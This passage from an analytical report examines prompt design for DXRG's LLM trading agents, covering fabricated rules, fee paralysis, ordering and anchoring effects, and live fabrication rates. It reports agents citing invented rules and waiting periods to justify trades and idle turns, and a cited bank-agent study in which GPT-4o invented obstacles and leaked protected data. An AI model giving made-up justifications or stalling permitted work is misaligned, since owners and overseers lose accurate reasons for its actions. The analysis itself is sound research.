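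Chess and similar games have rules about repetition, but this game had none. Wang and colleagues also planted patterns that resemble no familiar rule, such as moves that all fell on one diagonal or in the corners, and the models invented no rules from these in 180 attempts. The models apparently applied a rule they knew from other games. Trading agents may likewise apply familiar rules about reserves and rebalancing, which are common in investment advice, though nobody has tested this in the same way.

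Wang and colleagues then changed the prompt one part at a time. The original instruction told the model that it was looking at failing games and should remove the failures. Replacing this with a neutral instruction to propose whatever the records warranted reduced the inventions from 15 of 60 to none. Adding one sentence to the original instruction, stating that the legality tags were authoritative and the rule set complete, also reduced them to none. The added sentence did not name the invented rule or tell the model to hold back.

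DXRG's instruction to follow only rules written in the prompt resembles the sentence about completeness. Wang and colleagues' results make it plausible that this instruction caused much of the drop in fabricated rules and that the list of forbidden motives added little. The evidence is thin, though, because one model, GLM-5.1, produced 11 of the 15 fabrications, and zero cases in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

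Their results also suggest that a fix that works for single decisions may not last over many. In another experiment, the models worked through four rounds and could add safeguards but not remove them. The instruction was neutral, and the prompt reported that nothing had gone wrong. By the fourth round, the unnecessary safeguard had appeared in 11 of 60 runs. Five of those runs came from a model that had invented nothing in single attempts. A trading agent makes thousands of decisions. When live trading began, 13.3% of trades cited an invented rule, compared with 3% of test sales.

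### Prohibitions that name what they forbid

DXRG's prompt quotes the phrases it prohibits. An agent therefore read "Rule A" and "buffer rebuild" on every turn. Telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of one, and several researchers have tested whether language models react similarly.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small Qwen model 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. In a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment, the model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. The ban raised that probability in 27% of the cases where the model went on to use the word, and in 13% of the cases where it didn't. Banning a word can therefore prime the model to use it, but in most failures the ban was too weak.

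Across Rana's successes and failures, weighted by their numbers, a ban lowered the probability of very likely words by about 56 percentage points on average. For unlikely words, the average change was close to zero because a few large increases cancelled out many small decreases. If the same holds for trading agents, quoting "buffer rebuild" in a ban helps when agents already tend to cite it and does little when they don't. This is only a rough guide, because one-word answers from a 7-billion-parameter model differ greatly from the reasoning of DXRG's 235-billion-parameter model.

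Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a stronger effect in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They told nine open models not to mention a certain word, inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely the model was to produce the word next. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long insertion. The effect was largest when the inserted text was on a related subject. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect.

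DXRG's prompt had some of the features that worsened results in this experiment. The prohibitions were in the operating rules near the start, followed by market data, strategies, holdings and the memory log, all about trading. Dividing DXRG's total token count by its number of calls gives about 9,300 tokens per call, far more than Mann and colleagues tested.

However, their main comparison is with prompts that have the longest inserted text, rather than prompts without a ban. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model having just read the word, which would also happen if the prompt mentioned the word without forbidding it. They also measured probabilities rather than complete answers, and some of the nine models had not been trained to follow instructions.

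*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests how easily a concept can be recovered from a model's internal activity when the prompt forbids it, simply mentions it, or leaves it out. A forbidden concept was harder to recover than a mentioned one, but much easier than an absent one. There was no consistent sign that a ban made a concept more prominent than an ordinary mention did. Banning "Rule A" in a prompt therefore probably brings the idea to mind less than endorsing it would, but more than not mentioning it.

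One alternative is to tell the model what to do. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) concerns models that write out reasoning for an answer they already have. Telling a model not to reveal the answer still biased its reasoning towards that answer, even when the model didn't copy it. The paper argues, by analogy with human psychology, that this happens because the model must keep the answer in mind to avoid it. Giving the model a structure to follow worked better. DXRG's list of valid reasons to sell is a structure of this kind, so its prompt combined both approaches.

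Written guidance can also fail for reasons unrelated to priming. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents given guidelines but no new tools did worse than agents without guidelines in several categories of misbehaviour. It attributes this to a mismatch between the guidelines, which called for careful, precise edits, and the agents' tools, which were all general-purpose. DXRG's prompt had a somewhat similar gap. DXRG told agents to check that they could cite exact text, but an order came with only an optional strategy label and a one- or two-line note, which had to name the strategy or slider and the main market signal.

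The fall to 3% suggests that DXRG's edits together helped more than any priming from the quoted phrases hurt, at least in what agents wrote when they sold. It does not show that quoting the phrases helped. DXRG could have tested this by running the final prompt on its 3,000 saved situations with the list of forbidden motives, without it, and with a plain statement that the written rules were complete. Barton and colleagues report no such comparison.

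## How wording, order and numbers in a prompt turn into rules

"Rule A" had no source in DXRG's prompt. In other failures during the same tests, agents gave a real sentence from the prompt more force than DXRG intended. A developer can address those failures by moving, rewording or deleting the sentence, but has no sentence to edit when an agent invents the rule.

The line between giving a fact too much weight and inventing a rule isn't always clear. An agent that turns down a promising trade because each swap costs 2.3% may be giving the fee too much weight, but it hasn't invented anything. If it writes that the fee rule prohibits the trade, it has fabricated a prohibition.

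### A fee warning in the first paragraph

Barton and colleagues call the placement of the fee warning their cleanest example. In version 2.8 of the prompt, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and agents cited it in 3% of reasoning traces. In version 2.9, DXRG moved the sentence to the first paragraph, and with the same model, wording and market, the share rose to 74%.

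However, version 2.9 also introduced minimum rates of observing for each activity level. An agent trying to meet a minimum needs reasons to observe, and the fee is an obvious one. The rise of 71 percentage points is so large that the sentence's position probably caused much of it, but the new minimums may have contributed. DXRG could have isolated the effect of position by moving the sentence and changing nothing else.

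DXRG wanted agents to consider fees, so it used how often they cited fees as a diagnostic and never aimed for a particular rate. It wanted to remove "fee paralysis", in which agents noticed a market move but declined to act because of the cost. To do this, DXRG stopped presenting the fee as the first rule and placed it beside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10–50%. Fees were the leading reason for 32.5% of observations before the repair and less than 10% after it. Barton and colleagues don't report the separate effects of the new position and the new comparison.

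Agents could use the comparison to judge how large the fee was. Because the fee applies to both the purchase and the sale, the price has to rise about 4.8% for the owner to break even. That is a serious obstacle in a market that moves 1% a day, but a modest one if the market moves 30%.

But prices also fall, so a typical move can be a loss. An agent that can't predict the direction loses the fee on average, however large the moves are. In September, Barton and colleagues reported no directional edge in either of their systems. Fee paralysis went against the instructions of owners who had asked for active trading, but it may have saved some of them money.

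### Order effects in other models

Researchers knew about order effects before anyone built these agents. Barton and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues on the order of worked examples in prompts, and a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues on sensitivity to irrelevant features of prompt design. In a 2024 paper on long prompts, Liu and colleagues found that performance changed with the position of the key information. All of this work used static tasks, where a misplaced sentence causes one wrong answer, but in a trading loop the same sentence can affect thousands of decisions.

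Newer work supports the direction of DXRG's result for the type of model DXRG used. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measured how reliably models obeyed each item in a list of constraints. Qwen3, Llama and DeepSeek models followed early items more reliably than late ones, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did the reverse. DXRG's agents ran on a Qwen3 model, so a warning at the top of the prompt was well placed to be followed. The same edit might have had much less effect on Claude.

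The size of the effect is harder to generalize. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 two documents that disagreed. The model's preference for one reading position varied at least fivefold depending on the header's wording and how much text the documents shared, even though the disagreement stayed the same. The paper concludes that the effect of putting a document first is a property of the prompt template rather than the model. DXRG revised its template 24 times, so even its own figure for the fee sentence may not have held for the final version.

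Telling a model to pay equal attention to everything is not a reliable fix. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested models on tasks that involved processing many items at once, and varied the instructions while keeping the items and their orderings the same. It tried a hint to process all the items, a suggestion to work in groups and add up the results, and instructions the model wrote for itself. None consistently improved accuracy, and large gaps remained between the best and worst orderings.

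### Exceptions that came too late

DXRG's prompt contained guidance on how often to trade, and owners could write high-priority strategies to override it. Barton and colleagues found that when the overrides came after the guidance, the guidance still stopped the agent from trading in 68.6% of the turns on which it only observed.

The model receives the whole prompt before it starts to reason, but it generates its reasoning in sequence. Agents may have started with the pacing guidance, concluded that they should wait, and settled on observing before they considered the exception.

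DXRG's repair was a "skip gate", an instruction placed before a blocking section that tells the agent when to bypass it. The final prompt has the agent deal with the owner's high-priority strategies before it considers the sliders:

1. Sort each directive into an immediate action ("sell 50%"), a triggered action ("when price drops Y%"), a restriction ("avoid Y") or a hold.
2. If an immediate action is pending and feasible, carry it out.
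3. If the condition for a triggered action has just occurred, carry that out.
4. If a restriction or hold is active and the vault complies with it, observe.
5. If a condition has not yet occurred, keep monitoring it and trade normally on the sliders.

The section on waiting periods also opens with its exception. The prompt normally requires a wait of about 20 minutes between purchases of the same token, but immediate and triggered actions are exempt. Suppose an agent bought a token ten minutes ago, and the owner then writes a high-priority instruction to buy more immediately. The agent now reads the exemption before the waiting rule, so it can place the order.

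The fourth step may have introduced a new problem. An agent that followed it literally would observe whenever it complied with a restriction. An owner who wrote "avoid Y" and set trading activity to 5 presumably wanted frequent trades in all the other tokens, but the agent could cite actual prompt text to justify doing nothing. DXRG condensed the excerpts it published, so the full prompt may have qualified this step.

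Barton and colleagues don't report how often observations were blocked after the repair, or how many of the agents had a high-priority strategy that should have overridden the pacing guidance. So the 68.6% measures how often pacing stopped a trade, but we can't tell how many of those trades should have gone ahead. The main evidence for skip gates is DXRG's statement that they worked.

A small outside example supports this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that kept timing out because it tried to read files it couldn't access. An automated optimizer added an instruction not to use the file tools when they were unavailable, but placed it below an emphatic instruction to read a reference file first. This fixed two of four failing cases. The optimizer then moved the exception to the top and labelled it a "superseding priority override", which fixed the other two. There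 were only four cases, and as with DXRG's fee repair, position and wording changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

Putting the override at the end of the prompt would not be a safe alternative. *Harness-IF* (2026) gave nine older model builds pairs of conflicting instructions from different parts of a coding agent's prompt. The user's message came last, but it only tied for priority with the system prompt and the project files, ahead of tool descriptions and skill descriptions. The test used four invented conflicts, and only six of the nine builds produced this exact ranking.

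Models can learn to rank instructions by source. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that system instructions should outrank the user's, and the user's should outrank tool output. They found that models without explicit training treated all sources alike. Such a ranking would not have helped DXRG much, because its template put the pacing guidance and the owner's strategies into the same compiled text. The agent had to tell them apart by position, headings and priority labels.

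Moving text to a different source also has no predictable effect. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) placed the same rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. The rules came before the task either way, so the main change was whether they had the system or user role. With 160 rules, using the user's message instead of the system prompt raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. It raised compliance by 5.1 points for one Qwen model and lowered it by 1.8 points for another, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for others in the same family.

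### Wording that adds authority

Removing law-like wording was one of the three edits behind the fall in fabricated sell rules from 57% to 3%. DXRG did not test this edit separately, but two outside experiments show that authoritative wording alone can change what a model does.

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) put short phrases before one request in a prompt to make it seem more important. To rule out position as the cause of any difference, it also tested meaningless text in the same place. The meaningful phrases raised compliance with that request by 43% to 233% across five models. The two Qwen models complied most, at 64% and 60%, compared with 40% for Kimi and 44% and 27% for two Mistral models.

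*Words Speak Louder Than Order* found that the description of a document's source shifted Gemma 4's answer by 1.054 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability), while reading position shifted it by 0.265. If these are differences in log-odds, the description multiplied the odds of an answer by about 2.9 and position multiplied them by about 1.3.

A heading such as "RULE:" might therefore make a model give more weight to the text that follows, so DXRG's decision to remove such language was sensible. But these experiments concern real requests and documents, and they don't show that rule-like wording leads a model to invent more rules, which is what DXRG's edit would need to have prevented.

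### Minimums and maximums that became targets

In version 2.9, DXRG gave each level of the trading activity slider a minimum percentage of turns on which to observe, intending these percentages as loose pacing. By version 2.12, raising the slider no longer reliably led to more trading. Agents traded on 10.7% of turns at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4, but only 8.3% at level 5, where they should have traded most.

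Barton and colleagues say that the model read the minimums as targets. This can't be the whole explanation if the minimum was lowest at level 5, as one would expect. Suppose the minimums were 90% at level 3 and 80% at level 5. Agents that hit them exactly would have traded on 10% and 20% of turns, so the higher setting would still have produced more trading. DXRG hasn't published the percentages, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

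Part of the difficulty may be that an instruction to observe 80% of the time describes many turns, while an agent chooses one action at a time. At best, it can count the trades in its memory log and decide whether it has used up its allowance. Agents at level 5 would have had more recent trades in their logs, so they may have concluded more often that it was time to wait, though nobody has tested this.

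Barton and colleagues don't state how many turns these figures cover, which makes the gap between levels 4 and 5 hard to interpret. The gap could easily be chance in a replay with 60 samples per level, but chance is a very unlikely explanation in a multi-turn run with 2,000 agents. Three revisions came between the introduction of the minimums and the measurement, and any of them could have contributed.

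DXRG replaced the percentages with comparative language tied to new market signals, and the slider then worked in the right order. In the live deployment, agents at level 1 traded on 2.8% of turns and agents at level 5 on 16.8%. One surviving instruction, for levels 4 and 5, is to observe instead of trading if the trade would repeat a recent one in the same token without meaningful new evidence. An agent can apply this within one turn using the market data and its log. It has no quota to fill, and the prompt still shows that its setting is, say, 4 out of 5. This probably explains why comparative wording restored the order. Because DXRG removed the numbers and added the link to market signals at the same time, its test can't show whether both changes were necessary.

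Comparative language has a drawback too, because it makes it harder to show that an agent broke an instruction. A developer can check from the log whether an agent observed on at least 80% of turns, but whether evidence was "meaningful" is a matter of opinion.

The phrase "allocate up to 33%" caused a similar problem with trade sizes. It permits any share from nothing to a third, but agents treated a third as the correct share for each token, and some traded back towards it on every turn. An obligation to hold a third is a fabricated rule as defined here, although the agents derived it from real text.

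Suppose a vault holds equal values of three tokens, and one rises by 10%. That token now makes up 35.5% of the vault. To restore equal shares, the agent sells about 2.2% of the vault's value and spends the proceeds on the other two tokens. This costs little, roughly 0.1% of the vault in total, but it takes three turns because the agent can make only one trade per turn, and prices move again in that time. An agent that keeps doing this in a market with large daily moves continually pays fees to maintain equal shares, which nobody asked it to do.

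Agents can also turn wording without numbers into rules. For owners with a low risk setting, the final prompt includes an instruction to prefer tokens with some track record and a clarification that this does not mean requiring calm tokens. DXRG presumably added the clarification because agents had treated the preference as a requirement or seemed likely to.

Close attention to numbers is useful when the number is an instruction. In DXAP, when owners named a leverage in their strategy text, the leverage agents used followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean identical rankings). Prompts need to distinguish limits, instructions and rough guidance. DXRG's final prompt mostly reserved exact numbers for real limits, such as waiting periods and caps on purchases.

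### Numeric anchoring

The closest well-known effect in psychology is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an arbitrary number they were given earlier. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews recent work that finds similar effects in language models' estimates, negotiations and decisions. Some of that work suggests that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate. This could matter for trading agents, which rarely have good reason to be confident about a memecoin.

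Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each model answered a management question on a numbered scale, with and without an irrelevant number in the prompt. Kraishan scored the difference as

*s* = *k*(μ_T − μ_C) / (*n* − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the number, *n* is the number of options on the scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means movement towards the anchor. The average score was 0.163, or about 16% of the length of the scale. All seven models moved towards the anchor, from 0.11 for the Qwen3 reasoning model to 0.20 for Claude Haiku without reasoning.

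More reasoning did not reduce the effect. An instruction to restate every number before answering lowered the average score by only 0.015, which could have been chance with just five anchoring questions. Writing a number down also made little difference in DXAP, where agents that stated their liquidation distance took positions of the same size as agents that didn't.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question, anchor distance, anchor presentation and outlier treatment. The results ranged from reverse anchoring, where answers move away from the number, to effects stronger than those typical in people. A researcher could have picked combinations to support almost any conclusion, which is a reason to distrust any single estimate. Kraishan fixed his questions before collecting data, which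 guards against such selection, but five questions can't represent the full range.

Vaccaro's warning also applies to DXRG. Its 24 revisions allowed many before-and-after comparisons, and Barton and colleagues report a handful. They disclose the number of revisions, but a figure chosen because it was very bad would probably have improved somewhat in the next test even without a revision.

Anchoring explains only part of number hardening. It could explain why agents drifted towards 33% when any share up to 33% was acceptable, but not why they returned to that share on every turn. To do that, they had to treat it as an obligation. Anchoring experiments also use numbers that are irrelevant to the answer, whereas a maximum allocation is relevant and the agent misinterprets it.

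### A crash without its payout

DX Terminal Pro periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value, in an event called a "reap". The system used the money in that token's trading pool to buy the leading token, and holders of the eliminated token received a proportional payout from a reserve. An agent therefore couldn't fully judge a token's value from its falling price alone.

In a test before launch, a token called DOGPANTS crashed ahead of its elimination, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The prompt displayed the crash prominently, and agents concluded that their reason for holding the token no longer applied. That is a valid reason to sell under the final prompt, so the agents did not invent a rule, but they gave too little weight to a market mechanism that could have made holding worthwhile.

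Whether an agent should have sold depends on the payout. Selling a DOGPANTS token at price *P* and buying the leading token leaves 0.977²*P*, or about 0.955*P*, after two fees. Holding is better if the payout in the leading token is worth more than that for each DOGPANTS token. Barton and colleagues say that holding could be the better choice but don't report the payout's value, so some of the sales may have been sound.

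DXRG rewrote the section to explain the payout before the crash, using text taken almost directly from the project's whitepaper. The share of ETH invested in the affected test population later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%, the largest change in the series of tests. Barton and colleagues stress that the new text described the mechanism and left the decision to the agent. But the final prompt leans towards holding, since it includes a warning that selling before a reap can forfeit the payout and add fees.

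The rewrite changed both what the prompt explained and the order of the explanation, so the result doesn't show whether the problem was missing information, poor ordering or both. The measure is also indirect. The share of ETH invested shows that agents became more willing to own tokens, but Barton and colleagues don't report how many agents sold a doomed token after the change.

DXAP provides better evidence that what a prompt displays can steer an agent without any instruction. Its prompts listed the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three tokens with the highest trading volume, out of about 100 that agents could trade. These tokens made up 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected if agents had chosen at random.

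Tokens with big price moves might attract traders even if the prompt didn't display them, so Barton and colleagues compared the third-ranked gainer, which the prompt displayed, with the fourth, which it didn't. Market conditions were very similar for tokens on either side of this cutoff. Agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked gainers and 160 in fourth-ranked ones. Using a statistical model of the jump at the cutoff, Barton and colleagues estimated the ratio at 1.75 (interval 1.49 to 2.06), which they call the one clean causal result in their September paper. Agents partly treated the list as a shortlist, though no instruction restricted them to the displayed tokens.

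### Instructions that conflict

An owner can also give an agent conflicting instructions. Barton and colleagues mention an owner who writes a strategy to hold a token permanently but sets the holding style slider to short. The agent has to favor one instruction over the other, and it may explain its choice with a precedence rule that nobody wrote. The harness could detect this conflict before trading starts and ask the owner to resolve it.

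DXRG's two systems handled such conflicts in opposite ways. In DX Terminal Pro, agents with the lowest activity setting and insistent strategy text traded on 3.95% of turns, compared with 1.51% otherwise. The text had some effect, but the slider still kept trading rare. In DXAP, strategy text routinely overrode the same kind of slider, and agents traded far more often than their settings indicated. The systems had different models, markets, tools and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show why the results differed.

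The DX Terminal Pro result may itself be a case of text having too much influence. The prompt ranked medium-priority strategies above the sliders and low-priority ones below them. If the insistent text was medium priority, the slider had more influence than it should have had under that ranking. Barton and colleagues don't break the figures down by priority.

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied what happens when an agent can't satisfy all its instructions. They used GPT-4o as a customer service agent in simulated divisions of a bank. The agent had to help with a request, but the software blocked the action needed to fulfill it, and the prompt increasingly limited what the agent could say about the reason. In six of eight 60-turn conversations, the agent invented an obstacle, such as a fault in a billing system that its prompt never mentioned. It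 did so in 1 to 30 turns of each of those six conversations.

With the less restrictive prompts, the agent invented nothing in 360 turns, but it broke real rules by revealing protected data 62 times and dropping its assigned role 26 times. It invented obstacles after the researchers had closed off those options. In a further set of single trials, the agent used correct account data if it received the data before inventing anything, but ignored the data after three or more turns of invention.

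These results support a link between conflicting instructions and fabrication, but they don't isolate conflict as the cause. Some prompts permitted plausible explanations, hinted at evasion, or included fragments of error messages that the agent completed. All the results come from one older model. The fabrication counts are also uncertain in the case most relevant to trading. Rodríguez and colleagues' table records no fabrication in that condition, but they describe the agent citing "audit restrictions" that were absent from its prompt, which is very close to a fabricated rule.

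A DX Terminal Pro agent, unlike the bank agent, could always choose to observe. But it had to justify every action in a short note, even an observation, so an agent with no particular reason to wait still had to give one.

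## February and March 2026: fabricated rules in a live market

DXRG ran DX Terminal Pro with real money from February 26 to March 18, 2026. As trading began, DXRG (2026) announced that more than 1,500 people had deposited over $6.1 million. It warned them that agents might act unpredictably and that they could lose everything. By the end, owners had deposited 4,984 ETH in 3,505 vaults, of which 3,454 were active.

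Barton and colleagues gave every agent the same model, prompt template and order checks so that differences in behavior would come mainly from the owners' mandates and each vault's history. The agents took 7.5 million turns and roughly 300,000 blockchain actions, producing about $20 million in trading volume.

Most vaults did not trade for the whole 21 days. An agent taking 12 turns an hour without stopping would have taken 6,048 turns, but the 3,454 active vaults averaged about 2,200 each, or roughly a week of continuous trading. Late starts, pauses and closures presumably account for the difference, so the agents trading in the third week were not the same group as in the first.

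The agents followed their owners' real settings fairly well. For example, agents with the trade size slider set to 1 spent about 2% of their available ETH on a purchase, and those set to 5 spent about 95%. An agent could obey a setting and still invent a reason for the trade.

### What owners got back

The median vault returned 0.492 times its owner's stake, and 16.2% of vaults finished in profit. As a group, however, owners withdrew 4,589 ETH, or 92% of what they had deposited, according to Barton and colleagues. Agents may never have traded some of that ETH, but the gap between 92% and the median of 49% suggests that a minority of vaults gained much of what the others lost.

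Nobody can attribute these losses to fabricated rules, because there was no comparison group of agents that invented no rules. There are other plausible causes: fees were high, the tokens were speculative, and agents often bought the same one at the same time. On March 1, 1,544 vaults bought a token called FEET within an hour. Of 908 launch-day buyers, only 82 still held the token when DXRG measured their results, and 89% of those were at a loss. The agents didn't communicate, but they all read the same market data with the same model, and each purchase raised the trading volume that the others saw next.

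### The live fabrication rates

The April paper did not report how often agents fabricated rules in live trading. Barton and colleagues gave those rates in one sentence in September. The share of trades with a fabricated rule fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks, while the share of observations with one stayed between 41% and 54%.

The paper doesn't say how these decisions were labelled, how many were sampled, or whether a person checked any of the labels. It grades most findings in that part as "firm", which requires a registered analysis, uncertainty intervals that account for similarities between trades on the same day, and at least one robustness check. But it reports no interval or robustness check for the fabrication rates.

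It is also unclear what counted as a fabrication in an observation. The prompt banned invented numeric thresholds. If an agent waits because a token is up only 3% and it wants to see 5%, a strict labeller would flag the 5% as invented, though it could also be seen as ordinary judgement. Refusals may be especially likely to be flagged this way, because explaining why an agent didn't buy usually implies a standard that the token failed to meet. The true rate of invented obligations could therefore be well below 41%.

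### Why 13.3% is not a rise from 3%

It is tempting to read the figures as one series, in which fabrication fell from 57% to 3% in testing, jumped to 13.3% at launch and then fell to 6.1%. But the test figures cover only decisions to sell, and the live figures cover purchases as well. If σ is the share of trades that are sales, *x* the fabrication rate among sales and *y* the rate among purchases, then the rate among all trades is

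*F* = σ*x* + (1 − σ)*y*.

Neither paper reports σ for the sampled trades. If it was one half and the rate among sales stayed at 3%, the combined rate of 13.3% would mean that 23.6% of purchases cited an invented rule. With the same σ, if no purchases cited one, the rate among sales would have been 26.6%. The live figure therefore doesn't show whether the repair held fully for sales or largely failed.

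The test and live agents were also set up differently. DXRG had generated many of the test configurations at random, while live owners wrote their own strategies and could change them at any time. The test figures therefore don't predict the live ones, and comparing the two doesn't show how well the repair worked in the live market.

There is no test figure to compare with the observation rate, so the prompt edits may have lowered it or made no difference.

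### Millions of invented reasons to wait

A rough estimate assumes that all 300,000 blockchain actions were trades and that the published rates held throughout. In that case, about 18,000 to 40,000 trades cited a fabricated rule. The remaining 7.2 million turns were nearly all observations, and about 3 to 4 million of those cited one. The agents would therefore have used fabricated rules to justify waiting somewhere between 70 and 210 times as often as to justify trading. The fabrication rate over all turns would be about 40–52%.

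These are counts of turns. The number of distinct rules is certainly much smaller, because an agent can cite the same nonexistent waiting period in a hundred turns.

The invented rules also prevented far fewer than 3 million trades. Agents traded on only about 4% of turns, so most of these turns would have ended in an observation anyway. If, without the invented rules, agents had traded on these turns as often as on the rest, they would have made about 200,000 to 320,000 more trades, roughly doubling the total. If they would have made the same decisions without the invented rules, the number of prevented trades is close to zero.

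A similar estimate suggests that trades made for invented reasons cost little in fees. At 2.3%, fees on $20 million of volume come to about $460,000. If the 18,000 to 40,000 trades were of average size, their share was about $28,000 to $61,000, or $8 to $18 per active vault. The first 1,500 or so depositors had put in an average of about $4,000. Fees on these trades therefore can't explain why the median vault lost half its value, although some agents may have paid far more than the average. The estimate excludes any gains or losses from price changes after the trades.

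The agents had no edge in predicting which way prices would move, so an agent that invented a reason to wait and kept its ETH probably saved its owner money on average. But an agent that invented a reason not to sell a collapsing token lost its owner money.

### A falling rate under a frozen prompt

Barton and colleagues say the final prompt and harness ran unchanged for the 21 days. If so, prompt edits can't explain why the fabrication rate among trades halved.

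The published prompt raises a small doubt about the freeze. It is labeled the "final-day" template, "derived from" a late version numbered 2.30, and it includes the statement that the tournament is in its final stage, which would have been false in the first week. The harness may have inserted this wording automatically, as it did with other passages that depended on the state of the market, and that would be consistent with a freeze. Someone may also have edited the template near the end. The published excerpt shows no condition around the sentence, but it is condensed, so a condition may have been left out.

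That passage concerned the elimination of tokens, so an edit to it on the last day could hardly have caused a fall over three weeks. Earlier edits to other passages could have, and a reader would need the template from the first day to rule them out. Barton and colleagues' explicit statement makes such edits unlikely.

Owners could rewrite their strategies during the run, and those who saw odd trades may have made their instructions more precise. The mix of vaults also changed. Suppose one group of agents cited invented rules in 20% of trades and another in 5%, and neither ever improved. The overall rate would still fall from 13.3% to 6.1% if the first group's share of trades dropped from about 55% to 7%. That is a large shift, but it is conceivable because so many vaults were active for only part of the run.

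However, a clearer strategy or a better-behaved agent should help on every turn, so under either explanation, inventions should have become less frequent in observations too. The observation rate apparently did not fall, which favors causes that affected trades more than observations.

One such cause is the amount of cash in the vaults. A new vault typically held ETH and few or no tokens, and several of the invented motives that DXRG banned, such as "idle ETH urgency", are reasons to spend cash. As agents bought tokens, they had less idle ETH to cite. They also had more real reasons to trade. A stop-loss or a profit target applies only to a token the agent already holds, and the eliminations, which DXRG (2026) had scheduled for days 7 to 19, gave agents another real event to cite. These changes would reduce the fabrication rate among trades even if agents remained just as inclined to invent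 rules. Nobody has tested this explanation, but DXRG could by comparing purchases with sales, and new vaults with old ones, within the same week.

The growing memory logs may have contributed too, though a longer record could either anchor an agent in real events or preserve its inventions.

The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance. At the usual 5% level, it would be statistically significant with 200 trades from each period but not with 100. But trades on the same day share the same market, so they carry less information than independent ones. For positions in DXAP, Barton and colleagues found that confidence intervals that ignore this are about 2.5 times too narrow. If the same applied here, DXRG would have needed about 800 trades from each period for the difference to be significant. It had labelled 4,900 traces before launch, so it could have used samples that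 large, but the paper doesn't show that it did.

### Why observations may have kept their inventions

The prompt required agents to observe if they couldn't cite exact text for a trade, but it set no similar test for observing. It also listed valid reasons for selling but none for waiting. Agents may therefore have learned from the prompt to justify trades more carefully than observations. This is a hypothesis, since Barton and colleagues don't explain the difference.

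Under this hypothesis, the requirement could have removed invented reasons from trades or turned trades with invented reasons into observations with invented reasons. The second effect can explain only a little of the observation rate. There were about 24 observations for every trade, so even if the checks had blocked another 300,000 trades and each had become an observation with an invented reason, those would make up only about 4% of all observations. Most of the invented reasons in observations must have come from turns when the agent wasn't close to trading.

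Many agents could have truthfully explained a decision not to trade by citing their low activity setting, which makes the high rate of fabricated rules harder to understand. The average trade rate was about 4%, close to the 2.8% at the lowest activity setting, so a large share of turns probably came from vaults whose owners wanted little trading. But an agent's note also had to name a market signal, and on a quiet turn there may have been none worth naming. The agent may then have made up a threshold or a waiting period.

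The prompt gave agents with a high-priority strategy more text to cite, including standard phrases for noting, for example, that a restriction was active, that the vault complied with it, and that the agent was therefore observing. If agents invent reasons for observing because they lack text to cite, these agents should have invented fewer than agents that had only sliders. DXRG's logs contain the data needed to check this, but neither paper reports the comparison.

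The trade figures also show the limits of the requirement. The prompt's checks should have stopped agents from making any trade they could justify only with an invented rule, but at launch about one trade in eight cited such a rule. Some of those agents may also have had a valid reason, but others must have skipped the check or wrongly concluded that they had passed it. Of the valid orders that DXRG submitted, 99.9% settled, but that rate doesn't measure whether the agents had valid reasons for placing them.

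### Vague and concrete mandates

Vague mandates are a plausible source of invented rules. An agent told to "outperform" has no specific rule to cite when it sells or waits, whereas an agent told to "sell half if the price drops 15%" can truthfully justify either decision by whether the price has dropped that far. The results of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents often hallucinated when instructions were ambiguous or incomplete, also support this explanation.

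DXRG's evidence on this is about profit, not fabrication. In April, Barton and colleagues reported that owners whose instructions specified exit conditions or parameter changes finished in profit 4.2 times as often as owners who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. In September, they reported the same ratio for owners who wrote concrete, numeric instructions, but compared them with "the median".

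The two versions can't both be right if "the median" means the typical vault. Since 16.2% of all vaults made a profit, 4.2 times that rate would be 68%, but the highest rate Barton and colleagues describe for any active group was 41%, among 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy fields but never the chat. The April version is easier to reconcile with the other figures. If at most 41% of owners with concrete instructions made a profit, then at most about 10% of owners with vague ones did, and the overall rate of 16.2% falls between the two.

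Even the April comparison is observational, as Barton and colleagues acknowledge. Owners who specify exits may be more experienced or watch their vaults more closely. An exit condition also helps directly in a market where the median vault lost half its value, because it can trigger the sale of a falling token whether or not the agent invents rules. The effects of other differences between owners are just as hard to separate. Vaults with mostly Chinese strategy text were profitable more often than those with mostly English text, but the two groups also differed in activity and in how specific their strategies were.

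Profit is a poor measure of rule-following. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four agents built by their own company, Hygentra. Each agent had a defined strategy and declared a stop and a target for each position. Across 2,627 closed positions, 82% of them simulated, 97.5% of the gross loss stayed within the declared stops. All four agents kept closely to their rules, but one lost an average of 0.043% per trade while another gained 0.836%.

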